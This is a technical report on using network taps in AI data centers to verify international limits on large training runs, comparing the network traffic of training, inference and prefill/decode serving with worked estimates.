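# Network Taps for Detecting Large-Scale AI Training

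## Network taps and the clusters they would watch

A network tap is a device that copies the traffic on a communication link while the original continues to its destination. Taps are common in finance because regulators want complete, time-stamped records of trading. The German stock exchange, for example, has disclosed that it runs dozens of them (Cankaya 2026, *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*).

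Some researchers want to install network taps in AI data centers. If two governments agreed to limit the training of very large AI models, each would want to know whether the other was complying. They could check the traffic on the cables between chips, because training a large model produces different traffic from running a finished one. Whether taps are worth installing depends on how large that difference is and whether it can still be detected when an operator tries to hide it.

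### Training and inference

A large language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and fixed arithmetic that uses them to predict what comes next in a piece of text. Pretraining sets the weights by starting with random numbers and adjusting them while working through an enormous body of text, usually over weeks or months.

The work goes in steps. In each step the chips take a batch of text from the dataset and run it through the model, which gives a probability to every possible next token (a token is a word or a piece of one). The text itself shows which token really came next, so the program can compute an error. It then works backwards through the arithmetic to find, for each weight, how the error would change if that weight went up or down a little. The resulting list of corrections, one per weight, is the gradient. The program applies it,

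new weights = old weights − (step size × gradient),

and moves on to the next batch.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) puts the training of the most powerful models of 2024 at roughly 10^25 arithmetic operations. A single modern chip performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second would need about 800 years for that, so developers divide the job among thousands of chips.

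The chips divide the work in two ways, usually both at once. In data parallelism, several copies of the model process different parts of the batch and arrive at different gradients. The copies must combine these before the next step or their weights would diverge. They usually do this with an all-reduce, an exchange that leaves every copy with the sum of all the gradients. In model parallelism, one copy is too large for a single chip, so several chips each hold a part and pass intermediate results back and forth within every step. Both methods need the network at every step. A model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes per number, has a gradient of 200 gigabytes, and every step produces a new one.

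Inference is the use of a finished model, with fixed weights and no gradient. The model produces one token at a time, adding each to the user's text before producing the next. To avoid reprocessing all the text for each token, the system stores intermediate results in a KV cache. A large model still needs several chips per copy, so inference also uses model parallelism, with heavy traffic among the chips that share a copy. But separate copies serve separate users and exchange little data. Reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on text it has generated itself, combines training and inference, which makes the distinction between them much less clear.

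### The parts of a cluster

The chips are accelerators built for AI arithmetic, either graphics processors (GPUs), mostly from Nvidia, or Google's TPUs. A server with several accelerators is a node, and nodes sit in cabinets called racks. A group of racks wired as one unit is a pod. Cankaya uses the example of a commercial pod from the server maker Supermicro, which has 32 nodes with eight Nvidia GPUs each, or 256 GPUs in all. A data center with 200,000 GPUs would hold nearly 800 such pods. Google's pods can be much larger, with more than 9,000 accelerators each.

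Very fast scale-up links connect the accelerators inside a rack or pod, and slower scale-out links connect the racks or pods to each other. The short links inside a rack are often copper and the longer ones optical fiber. Fiber is easier to tap, because a simple piece of glass can split light and nothing comparable exists for a fast electrical signal.

A cluster also has several networks. The compute fabric connects accelerators to one another and carries gradients and intermediate results. The storage fabric connects the accelerators to disks, carrying training data in and checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) out. External links connect the facility to the outside world and carry users' requests, the model's answers, and commands from the staff who run the facility. Networking texts call external traffic "north-south" and internal traffic "east-west".

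Cankaya warns that there is no standard layout. Some operators keep these networks physically separate, while others send storage and administrative traffic through the same switches. Separate networks are easier for outsiders to check, because a wire's position is better evidence of what it carries than a label inside the data.

Engineers rate network links in bits per second but measure files and memory in bytes. A byte is eight bits, so it is easy to make an eightfold error by confusing the two. A link of 400 gigabits per second (400 Gb/s) moves at most 50 gigabytes per second (50 GB/s). Cankaya's estimate of the 256-GPU pod's external traffic illustrates the conversion. Using throughput figures published by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, he estimates that the pod generates about 385,000 tokens per second when it serves a chatbot. Each token is sent with formatting that brings even a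 single short word to about 250 bytes, so the pod sends out 96 megabytes per second, or about 0.77 Gb/s. That is less than a tenth of the capacity of a cheap 10 Gb/s network card.

### What a tap records

A passive tap on an optical fiber splits off part of the light and lets the rest continue. An active tap receives the signal and retransmits it, so it can alter the timing or clean up the data, but it also adds some delay and another component that can fail.

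Data travels in packets, each with a header (addresses, length and so on) and a payload. A verifier could keep only the metadata from the tap's copy of the traffic, which shows who sends data to whom, how much and when. Metadata reveals little about the operator's secrets and takes little storage, but it is easier to fake than payloads because an operator can pad its traffic with junk or change its timing.

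Reading the payload would reveal far more, including things no operator would hand to a rival, such as model weights and users' conversations. The usual compromise is for the tap to keep only a hash, a short fingerprint of the content. A verifier can use it later to confirm that the data the operator produces is the data that crossed the network. The operator has to store the data itself, and the hash provides no assurance until someone checks the data against it.

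### The operator and the verifier

Suppose two states agree not to train any model above a set amount of computation, but both may keep running the models they have. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider nearly the same agreement between the United States and China. They limit the size of pretraining runs because it is sometimes a proxy for risk, and they say later agreements may also have to cover inference and post-training.

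The operator runs the data center and must show what it is used for (many papers say "prover"). The verifier checks the operator's claims. In a treaty between two powers, each would probably be both operator and verifier. Neither trusts the other, because the operator might route traffic around a tap or tamper with its reports, and the verifier might use the tap to steal weights. Cankaya assumes that both sides have the resources of a leading state, and that they cooperate openly while ready to cheat in secret. That is a harsh assumption, but a treaty between rivals would probably need it. A domestic regulator dealing with a company that fears prosecution could make a much milder one.

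*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes checking declared uses from searching for undeclared ones. If an operator declares that a pod spent March answering chatbot requests, the verifier can test whether the declared model produced those answers by picking a few moments at random and examining them closely. Ruling out a hidden training run on the same pod is harder, because the verifier has to account for every path that could have carried the run's traffic, for the whole month. A tap on half the cables is therefore useful for testing the declaration but may be of very little help in ruling out a hidden run.

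One way to bound hidden work is compute accounting, Scher and Thiergart's term for confirming what most of the chips were doing and then arguing that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. A data center with 10,000 accelerators has about 7.3 million accelerator-hours in a month. If the verifier has confirmed 95 percent of them, 365,000 remain. At 4 × 10^14 operations per second for each accelerator, that comes to roughly 5 × 10^23 operations, a twentieth of the 10^25 used to train the largest models of 2024. But a limit on the total size of a training run applies however long the run takes, and at the same rate the unconfirmed hours would add up to 10^25 operations in about nineteen months. Several data centers could also combine their unconfirmed hours to reach that total sooner.

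Taps also cannot detect undeclared use in a data center that nobody has declared. Finding such a data center depends on satellite images, intelligence services and the tracking of chip sales.

### How the proposal developed

Network taps came rather late to this literature. Scher and Thiergart cite Yonadav Shavit's 2023 work for the idea that a verifier could re-run parts of a declared workload and compare results. For limits on the data flowing in and out of a group of chips, they cite 2024 work by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND. They found those limits promising because a low enough cap blocks the exchange of gradients but still lets text through. Also in 2024, Wasil and colleagues listed ten verification methods, from satellite images and whistleblowers to chips that report their own use, but did not include network taps.

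Scher and Thiergart also discussed "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees" (FlexHEGs), a proposal by Petrie and colleagues to put a secure processor beside each AI chip, in an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory or control which other chips it connects to. In 2025, Baker and colleagues grouped such devices with network taps and counted taps as one of six largely independent layers of verification. The others are security features inside the chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

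Taps are attractive, in their account, because states could retrofit some versions to chips already in use. But much is still missing. Someone still has to design and manufacture suitable taps, or find existing ones. Both sides need small computing clusters that they can jointly secure, where the analysis can run without leaking secrets. They also need a method for establishing, from the data that passed between accelerators, that a cluster ran the claimed workload *and nothing else*. Developing that method looks hardest, because it again involves searching for undeclared uses.

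Also in 2025, Harack, Trager and colleagues judged in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could not yet verify rules on data-center computation, but could within about five years of serious effort. They reached this fairly hopeful view despite pessimistic assumptions, for instance that developers will be able to spread the training of a large model over many sites with little loss, so that small data centers need watching too. One scheme they describe combines narrow-purpose verification hardware in data centers with a separate data center that both sides have checked and that runs the confidential analysis.

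The 2026 designs are more specific about which links to tap and how. Cankaya's estimates, updated in April, put taps on external links at under 0.01 percent of the cost of the data center and taps on internal optical links at roughly 0.2 to 1.5 percent. He would capture everything on the external links but only random samples on the compute fabric, where the volume is too great to capture in full. In June, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) specified a gateway that fingerprints all data entering or leaving a data center and removes hidden signals that fingerprints would miss. The design avoids any processor that both sides must trust, which is an advantage because rival states have no chip supplier they both trust. Cankaya and his colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers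 for a few months. That is cheap, but the estimate is of little use for judging a device that has to withstand a hostile state.

The field around this work is still small, but it has grown. More than 100 researchers and engineers attended a May 2026 workshop on how outsiders can get trustworthy evidence about AI systems, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a recap by the research organization FAR.AI.

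### Political status in late 2026

No agreement, pilot or official proposal that calls for network taps had come to light by early December 2026.

The closest thing to a diplomatic opening is a dialogue on AI between the United States and China. It was announced in September and was to meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). Its agenda is modest. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that he expected the two sides to share good practice in testing models before release, and that they had agreed on a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

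At their meeting in Shenzhen that month, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A tap in a data center could not check such a promise, because it can only help verify a limit on computing. Trump told the same summit that his country opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

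Domestic arrangements in the United States also rely on measures other than network taps. The companies that signed the administration's AI accord have agreed to hire outside auditors, set up internal controls and have a board committee review compliance, as listed in The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Nvidia will require cloud providers outside the United States to install a tool that confirms the identity and location of its chips, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. The tool helps against smuggling but doesn't show what a chip in its proper place is computing.

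Support for building the technology comes mostly from outside government. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, written for the think tank Institute for Progress, Fist, Khan and colleagues want the United States to speed up work on verification so that parties who distrust each other could make agreements, though they are unsure whether slowing AI down would be worthwhile.

The case for doing this early is practical. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, argues in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean switching data centers off and relying on inspectors and satellites, because the technical tools are not ready. Working taps, along with the other tools, would let the data centers come back on for inference.

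## The traffic that training produces

A training step has four stages: a forward pass through the model, a backward pass that computes the gradient, an exchange that combines the gradients from all copies of the model, and an update of the weights. The amount of data each stage sends over the network depends on how the developer has divided the job. The simplest division is plain data parallelism, in which every accelerator holds a complete copy of the model.

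*The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) works through an example the size of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The example has 128 million weights, which is tiny by current standards, but the same arithmetic applies to larger models. Eight GPUs share a batch of 524,288 tokens, about four times the length of Dante's *Divine Comedy*.

The step begins when the batch arrives over the storage fabric, about 2 megabytes for all eight GPUs together at four bytes per token. Each GPU runs its share of the text through its own copy of the model in the forward pass and computes a gradient in the backward pass, without using the network. At two bytes per number, each GPU now holds a 256-megabyte gradient that the other seven don't have. An all-reduce then combines the eight gradients, filling the compute fabric with traffic. The GPUs update their weights without using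 the network, because all eight apply the same correction to the same weights.

Almost all of the traffic is therefore gradients rather than text. In practice the stages overlap slightly, because software can start sending the gradients of the model's last layers while it is still working backwards through the earlier ones.

### The cost of an all-reduce

The all-reduce is one of several collective operations, which are exchanges in which every accelerator in a group takes part on a fixed schedule. In the crudest version, each of N accelerators sends its entire gradient, of size M, to each of the others. Each accelerator then sends (N − 1) × M in total, which is 1.8 gigabytes for each of the eight GPUs.

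Arranging the accelerators in a ring works much better. Each accelerator cuts its gradient into N equal pieces of size M/N. In every round, it sends one piece to its right-hand neighbor and adds the piece arriving from the left to its own copy of that piece. After N − 1 rounds, each accelerator holds one piece of the gradient summed across all accelerators. This half of the operation is called a reduce-scatter. In the other half, called an all-gather, the finished pieces travel around the ring for another N − 1 rounds, with each accelerator copying them instead of adding, until every accelerator has the full sum.

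Each accelerator has sent a piece of size M/N in each of 2(N − 1) rounds, so it has sent

2(N − 1) × M/N = [2(N − 1)/N] × M

and received the same amount. For the eight GPUs that is 448 megabytes each. With only two participants, each sends exactly M. As N grows the figure approaches 2M but never reaches it, so adding more copies barely changes the load on each accelerator, although the total for the cluster keeps growing.

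A tree is an alternative in which partial sums move up from the branches to a root and the result moves back down. It moves the same total data in fewer rounds, which suits small messages, but the load is uneven. Patarasuk and Yuan proved that in any all-reduce at least one participant must send 2(N − 1)/N × M, so no schedule can beat the ring on volume. *Bandwidth Optimal Pipeline Schedule for Collective Communication* (2023) restates the theorem.

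This lower bound is useful to a verifier because an operator cannot avoid the gradient traffic with a better schedule. The operator would have to use fewer bits per number, combine gradients less often (as in DiLoCo, a low-communication method), or move the exchange onto links without taps. The bound assumes that the accelerators add the gradients. A switch that adds them in transit would reduce what each accelerator has to send.

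Avesani and colleagues also trained the same kind of model on up to seven machines with one GPU each, joined by 10 Gb/s links, and captured the packets. Combining the gradients took 170 milliseconds of a 1,130-millisecond step with two GPUs, and 340 of 1,390 milliseconds with seven. If each number in the gradients was sent as two bytes, the ring formula gives 205 and 351 milliseconds at full link speed. The measured times are a bit shorter, probably because some of the sending overlapped with the backward pass. The formula is evidently about right, though the test provides little evidence about modern clusters, whose links are many times faster.

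### Other ways of dividing the work

Keeping a full copy of the model on every accelerator wastes memory. Avesani and colleagues estimate that training needs four to ten times as much memory as the weights alone. The accelerators also have to hold gradients, intermediate results and the running averages that many training methods keep for each weight. Sharded data parallelism saves memory by having each accelerator store only a slice and fetch the rest when needed. The two best-known versions are ZeRO and FSDP (Fully Sharded Data Parallel).

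ZeRO-1 and ZeRO-2 keep a full copy of the weights on every accelerator. Each accelerator receives the summed gradient for its own slice of the weights through a reduce-scatter, updates that slice, and shares the result through an all-gather. These are the two halves of an all-reduce with the weight update in between, so they produce the same volume of traffic as an all-reduce. ZeRO-3 and FSDP also split the weights across accelerators. They need an all-gather of the weights before the forward pass, another before the backward pass, and a reduce-scatter of the gradients afterwards. Each GPU sends (N − 1)/N × M in each of these three operations, so the total is one and a half times that of an all-reduce, or 672 megabytes for each of the eight GPUs.

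Slicing the weights also spreads the traffic over more of each training step. Because slicing sends the weights themselves across the network at every step, a tap that kept payloads would collect them.

The traffic in model parallelism is mostly activations, the intermediate results that one part of the model passes to the next. Their size depends on the amount of text and the model's width (how many numbers it uses to represent each token). In the GPT-2 example, the activations for 32 sequences of 1,024 tokens, with 768 numbers per token and two bytes per number, take up about 50 megabytes.

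Pipeline parallelism gives each accelerator a few consecutive layers. Each accelerator sends the 50 megabytes of activations to the next one on the forward pass and receives 50 megabytes of corresponding gradients on the backward pass. Only neighbors in the pipeline exchange data. Developers usually split the batch into micro-batches so that the later accelerators don't sit idle, which makes the transfers smaller and more frequent but doesn't change the total amount of data sent.

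Tensor parallelism splits the arithmetic inside every layer, so the accelerators must add up their partial results four times per layer, twice in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass. In Avesani and colleagues' example with eight GPUs, this summing step, called an all-reduce, involves 50 megabytes and happens every 1.5 milliseconds in the forward pass and every 3 milliseconds in the backward pass. Over twelve layers, each GPU sends about 4.2 gigabytes for one group of 32 sequences, more than nine times what it would send to combine gradients once. Developers therefore keep tensor parallelism on the fastest links they have. A related method, sequence parallelism, divides a long text among accelerators and also produces heavy traffic over short distances.

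Expert parallelism is used for mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and each token goes to only a few of them. The experts sit on different accelerators, so each accelerator sends some of its tokens to every other one in an all-to-all exchange and later gets the results back. With eight accelerators and one expert per token, each accelerator sends about 44 megabytes per exchange and 175 megabytes per layer over a full step. Unlike the other kinds, this traffic depends on the content of the text, which affects which experts receive more tokens.

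| Division | What moves | Between whom | When | Usual links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | Gradients | Matching accelerators in different copies | Once per step | Scale-out |
| Sharded data parallelism | Weights and gradients | Accelerators holding different slices | Before both passes and after the backward pass | Scale-out, often with some scale-up |
| Pipeline parallelism | Activations and their gradients | Neighbors in the pipeline | Every micro-batch | Either |
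| Tensor parallelism | Activations | The few accelerators sharing a layer | Four times per layer | Scale-up |
| Expert parallelism | Activations of individual tokens | All accelerators in an expert group | Four times per layer | Either |

Large training runs combine several of these kinds of parallelism, and estimates of how the traffic divides among them vary widely. *UB-Mesh* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a two-trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts model at Huawei. It attributes 52.9 percent of the traffic to tensor parallelism, 44.1 percent to sequence parallelism, 1.5 percent to expert parallelism, 1.3 percent to data parallelism and 0.1 percent to pipeline parallelism. Tensor traffic typically stays among 8 to 64 adjacent chips, while the gradients exchanged in data parallelism usually have to travel further.

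In *NIXT*, Jia, Das and colleagues (2026) report nearly the opposite split. They logged the collective operations of Nemotron-4, a 340-billion-parameter Nvidia model, during pretraining on 2,048 GPUs. About 70 percent of the bytes crossed the network between nodes, and 30 percent stayed on the fast links inside them. Neither split would be a safe guide to a third cluster, because the *NIXT* tool samples operations and logs only collective ones, and Liao and colleagues analyzed a different model designed for different hardware. In both cases, however, the main gradient exchange uses the longer links. A tap on those links might capture only a small percentage of all the bytes but still include the ones that matter most for detecting training.

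The layout of the Nemotron run shows how orderly the groups are. Each copy of the model occupied 64 GPUs, with eight-way tensor parallelism inside each node and eight pipeline stages across nodes. There were 32 copies, so the main gradient traffic ran in groups of 32 GPUs, with each GPU in a different node.

Limited link capacity also keeps traffic local. In *Meta's H100 clusters*, Lockwood reports that the cluster where Meta trained its Llama 3 models had links that could carry full traffic within a pod but were oversubscribed seven to one between pods. Meta's scheduler assigned machines to minimize traffic between pods.

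### A model with 671 billion parameters

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, is a more realistic example. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token uses only some of the weights, but a batch of millions of tokens will normally use every expert and produce a gradient with one number for each parameter. At two bytes per number, that gradient is 1.342 terabytes.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, assume that this amount goes out and the same amount comes in at every step, and that a step takes ten seconds. The total is 2.684 terabytes per step, or about 2.7 × 10^11 bytes per second in both directions combined (they print 2.6). The ring formula gives the same answer for two copies of the model. With many copies, each one sends and receives nearly twice its gradient, so the rate is about 2.7 × 10^11 bytes per second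 in each direction. Sharding the weights would raise that rate by half. These differences matter little for an estimate meant to be right within a factor of ten.

More importantly, this is the load of one whole copy of the model. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call it the load of a node, but the node in their matching estimate for inference has 72 GPUs, which is a full rack. Training this model takes 5.4 to 13.4 terabytes of memory by Avesani and colleagues' rule, or roughly 70 to 170 accelerators with 80 gigabytes each. If a copy occupies 128 accelerators in 16 nodes, each accelerator sends 2.1 gigabytes per second on average, or about 17 Gb/s. That is about 4 percent of a 400 Gb/s link, so a verifier looking only at the average load on one cable might not find it unusual.

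The figure depends heavily on step time and number format. The table shows how many gigabytes per second one copy sends when there are many copies.

| Bytes per number | 5-second steps | 10-second steps | 30-second steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 268 | 134 | 45 |
| 2 | 537 | 268 | 89 |
| 4 | 1,074 | 537 | 179 |

The highest value is 24 times the lowest, though both are for the same model. An operator can lengthen each step by putting more text into it, but past a certain batch size the model learns less from each token, which wastes computation. Using one-byte gradients instead of two-byte ones halves the traffic but makes the sums less precise. A verifier who sets a threshold from one assumed configuration could therefore be off by an order of magnitude even if the operator isn't trying to hide anything.

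The averages also don't show when the traffic is sent. In the 128-accelerator example, each accelerator has about 21 gigabytes to send per step. A 400 Gb/s link running at full speed carries that in 0.42 seconds, and it might carry no gradients for the remaining 9.6 seconds of the step.

### What measurements show

Operators' measurements confirm this pattern of bursts and silence. *RDMA over Ethernet for Distributed AI Training at Meta Scale* (Gangidi, Miao and colleagues, 2024) describes the network that carried Meta's training jobs, including a large version of Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs. The network had fewer flows (streams of packets between the same two endpoints) than an ordinary data center, and they were repetitive and predictable. They switched on and off within milliseconds, and during a burst a single flow could reach the full speed of the network card. In jobs with 128 GPUs, each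 GPU used about four connections on average for an all-reduce and fifteen for an all-to-all.

Their survey of about 30,000 jobs from late 2023 covers only jobs with up to 128 GPUs, so it leaves out the large language models. They argue that the results are still relevant because even a job with tens of thousands of GPUs divides them into groups of at most a few hundred for any one exchange of data. The Nemotron groups of 32 are consistent with that claim.

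Alibaba's engineers described much the same traffic in the same year. @Scale's *Alibaba HPN*, the summary of a conference talk, reports that ordinary cloud computing produced millions of small flows, mostly below 10 Gb/s, while each machine training a language model produced a few periodic bursts at around 400 Gb/s. According to Alibaba's paper, as quoted in slides hosted by the standards body IEEE, an ordinary cloud instance has hundreds of thousands of connections, while a training node has "very few". Both companies were explaining why they had to redesign their networks, so they had reason to stress the contrast, but they also spent a lot of money on the redesigns.

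These papers are two years old, and the equipment has changed since. Meta (2026) published the specification for MetaRoCE, a new protocol for moving data between accelerators over Ethernet. A tap that reads packet headers would need to support it. But the bursts come from the training job, which still has to combine its gradients whatever the protocol.

*Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (2025) reports measurements of the traffic within each training step of a 145-billion-parameter model. If the developer split the batch into m micro-batches, each GPU's traffic came in 2m blocks per step, m for the forward passes and m for the backward passes. Each block contained several tensor-parallel exchanges and one pipeline transfer, and their durations stayed the same throughout training. The model's design and the way the developer had divided it determined which GPUs exchanged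 data, so this could be worked out without measurement. An operator who declares a training run and its configuration therefore effectively specifies the traffic that the taps should record.

Message sizes are just as regular. In the Nemotron run, a few combinations of group and message size made up the great majority of operations, with messages of 13 to 27 megabytes between nodes and about 19 megabytes within them. Reduce-scatters accounted for 58.5 percent of the bytes and all-gathers for 41.2 percent. Complete all-reduces and broadcasts made up less than half a percent, so a detector trained to look only for the classic all-reduce would have missed almost all of the traffic. *Collective Communication Profiling of Modern-day Machine Learning Workloads* (2025) found that traffic was similar among language models such as Llama and DeepSeek, and among older image models, but differed between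 the two groups.

Traffic in real runs is still less regular than the formulas predict. When Jia and colleagues replayed one of the Nemotron exchanges between nodes on an otherwise quiet system, its speed had a standard deviation of 8 percent of the mean. During actual training, the standard deviation was 17 percent. The same exchange was slow at the start of the run and took about 70 seconds to settle. In a separate 16-GPU job, a faulty machine cut the main exchange to between a quarter and a third of its normal speed. A verifier who required perfectly even spacing would reject many genuine training runs.

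How often the monitor takes a reading also affects what the traffic looks like. Sarbakysh and Moskvin trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model with FSDP on two nodes with two GPUs each, joined by a 100 Gb/s link. Their monitor took a reading every 15 seconds, and their plot of five-minute averages was a nearly flat line at 2 to 3 gigabytes per second, about a fifth of the link's capacity. By their account, the true signal was a series of spikes close to the link's full speed, which the infrequent readings had smoothed away. Their setup was small and its internal links were slow, so the measured rate doesn't transfer to large clusters, but infrequent readings would smooth away spikes on any cluster. A network tap that timestamps each packet would preserve the spikes that are lost when a counter is read only a few times a minute.

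At longer intervals, training may pause while the accelerators save a checkpoint of their state, which stops the bursts on the compute fabric. Meta's clusters send checkpoints, training data and logs over a front-end network that is physically separate from the one that carries gradients. A checkpoint of the 671-billion-parameter model is at least 1.342 terabytes at two bytes per weight, and several times that if it includes the full training state. A verifier with taps on both networks could match a gap in the bursts on the compute fabric with a large write on the front-end network. Some software first copies the state into each node's main memory and writes it out while training continues, so the gap almost disappears but the write remains.

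## The traffic that inference and scientific computing produce

The simplest way to serve a language model is to put a whole copy of it in one rack. The chips constantly exchange activations over the rack's scale-up links, but only text has to enter or leave the rack.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate this traffic for a rack of 72 GPUs serving DeepSeek-R1, the 671-billion-parameter model from the gradient example. They assume that each GPU produces 10,000 tokens per second, which is near the top of what current hardware manages, and that each token takes two bytes:

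72 × 10,000 × 2 bytes = 1.44 megabytes per second.

If a training step takes ten seconds, one copy of the same model sends about 270 gigabytes of gradients per second, roughly 190,000 times as much.

Much of this gap depends on counting only two bytes per token. Chat services usually stream an answer token by token, and they wrap each token in a record with an identifier, a timestamp, the name of the model and other fields. Cankaya therefore allows 250 bytes per token in his estimate of 96 megabytes per second for a 256-GPU pod. At 250 bytes per token, the 72-GPU rack would send 180 megabytes per second while running the same model and producing the same answers, and the gap to training would shrink from a factor of 190,000 to about 1,500.

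The two estimates also assume different speeds. Cankaya's pod averages about 1,500 output tokens per second per GPU, because he uses DeepSeek's production figures from early 2025 and some of his GPUs only process prompts. His estimate per GPU is therefore only about 19 times the other one, even though he allows 125 times as many bytes per token.

The right figure for a verifier to use depends on where the operator adds the packaging. If a server at the edge of the facility adds it, a tap next to the rack would capture nearly bare tokens, and a tap on the external link would capture the full records. An operator could also send several tokens per record. Even the less favorable figure leaves a factor of 1,500, so there is a lot of room for error in the estimate for a self-contained rack.

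### Models spread over many nodes

DeepSeek serves its model from groups of nodes rather than from self-contained racks. In the production system that Cankaya takes his figures from, a group of four eight-GPU nodes (32 GPUs) processes prompts and a group of 18 (144 GPUs) generates answers. Others have copied the approach. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes an open-source version on 12 nodes.

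The model is a mixture of experts, and it runs fastest when each GPU holds only a few experts and processes many tokens with them. The price is that every token has to travel to its experts and back in each layer. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, work out this cost for the closely related V3 model. About 7,000 numbers represent each token, and the token goes to nine experts. Each number takes one byte on the way out and two on the way back:

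(1 + 2) × 9 × 7,000 = 189,000 bytes per token per layer.

Over 61 layers that comes to 11.5 megabytes to produce one token, which reaches the user in a 250-byte record. DeepSeek reported about 14,800 output tokens per second for each node that generates answers. Multiplying the two gives about 171 gigabytes per second per node, or 43 percent of what the node's eight 400 Gb/s network cards can carry. This rough figure ignores the experts that sit on the token's own node, though with 18 nodes they make little difference.

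If a copy of the same model in training occupies 16 nodes and takes ten seconds per step, each node sends an average of 17 gigabytes of gradients per second, a tenth of what a node sends to the experts while serving users. Training a mixture-of-experts model also involves sending tokens to experts, so a training cluster doesn't send less in total. But serving users also produces heavy traffic between nodes, so such traffic doesn't show that a cluster is training.

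DeepSeek's engineering choices can make a forward pass put more data per token on the scale-out links in inference than in training. During training, DeepSeek sends a token's data over the network to at most four nodes, once each, and the fast links inside each node carry it to the right GPUs. During online inference, it sends all the data through the network cards, which frees the GPUs' own processors for computing.

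Inference traffic still differs from training traffic in two ways. First, its bursts are much shorter. Zhao and colleagues assume that each GPU handles about 32 tokens at a time, in which case sending them to the experts and back takes 121 microseconds per layer. Gradient bursts last around 0.4 seconds every ten seconds in the earlier example with 128 accelerators. Second, tokens stay within a group of 18 nodes, which has all the experts they need, whereas gradients have to pass between all the copies of a model.

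Sarbakysh and Moskvin argue that inference doesn't require copies of a model to communicate with each other. They acknowledge that dozens or even a few hundred accelerators may exchange a lot of data to run one copy, so by "node" they effectively mean the whole group that holds it. Under that definition, the expert exchange doesn't contradict their argument. However, their experiments don't test this, because their language model ran on a single node during the inference test and the links between nodes carried only requests and answers.

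Newer hardware makes the simple case more realistic. Zhao and colleagues calculate that the same exchange would take under 7 microseconds in a 72-GPU rack with internal links of 900 gigabytes per second. An operator with such racks has a strong reason to keep all the experts of one model copy in one rack, which keeps this traffic off the scale-out links.

### Separate machines for prompts and answers

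A more serious problem for the argument is that some nodes process prompts while others write answers. The model can process all the tokens of a prompt at once, and the speed of this phase, called prefill, depends mainly on how fast the chips can do arithmetic. It has to write the answer one token at a time, and the speed of this phase, called decode, depends mainly on how fast the chips can read their memory. Many operators therefore run the two phases on different machines. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), by engineers at the Chinese developer Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, calls this the standard architecture for large-scale serving.

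The prefill machines and the decode machines hold separate copies of the model. The decode machines can't start on a request until they have the KV cache that the prefill machines built from the prompt, so every request moves a KV cache from one copy of the model to another.

For each token, every layer of an ordinary model stores two sets of numbers, the keys and the values. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) gives the size per token as

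2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number,

where a head is one of several parallel units that look back over the earlier text. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, this is 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes. DeepSeek-V3 stores a compressed version instead. Zhao and colleagues put it at 70,272 bytes per token, which agrees with the 1,152 bytes per layer in *Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* (2026) multiplied by 61 layers.

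DeepSeek reported an average of 73,700 input tokens per second for each prefill node. So each of these nodes handles

73,700 × 70,272 bytes = 5.2 gigabytes of KV cache per second,

or about 41 Gb/s. The throughput in the LMSYS test, 52,300 input tokens per second per node, gives 3.7 gigabytes per second.

| Traffic | Average per node | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Packaged answers from a decode node | 3.7 MB/s | To users |
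| KV cache from a prefill node | 5.2 GB/s | To the decode machines |
| Gradients, with ten-second steps | 17 GB/s | Between copies of the model |
| Expert exchange of a decode node | 171 GB/s | Within a group of 18 nodes |

The KV cache moves between copies, as gradients do, and a prefill node sends about a third as much KV cache data as a training node sends gradient data. If training steps took 30 seconds instead of ten, the two rates would be almost equal. This comparison somewhat understates the gap, because only a minority of serving nodes do prefill. In Cankaya's pod, which has six prefill nodes and 26 decode nodes, KV cache traffic averages about 1 gigabyte per second per node, and gradient traffic would average 17 times that. That margin is still far smaller than 190,000 or even 1,500. If a verifier used the text estimate to set a limit on traffic between nodes, the limit would block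 this kind of serving as well as training.

One remedy is to draw the boundary around the whole pod, so that prefill and decode both happen inside it and only text crosses it. The operator could not then lend spare prefill machines to another pod, which would reduce efficiency somewhat.

The figure of 5.2 gigabytes per second is also too high because it counts reused text. Operators keep the KV caches of earlier conversations on disk, and DeepSeek's 73,700 tokens include those whose caches were already stored. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) reproduces the company's statistics for one day, when 342 billion of 608 billion input tokens came from the disk cache. The prefill nodes computed the other 44 percent, which corresponds to 2.3 gigabytes per second.

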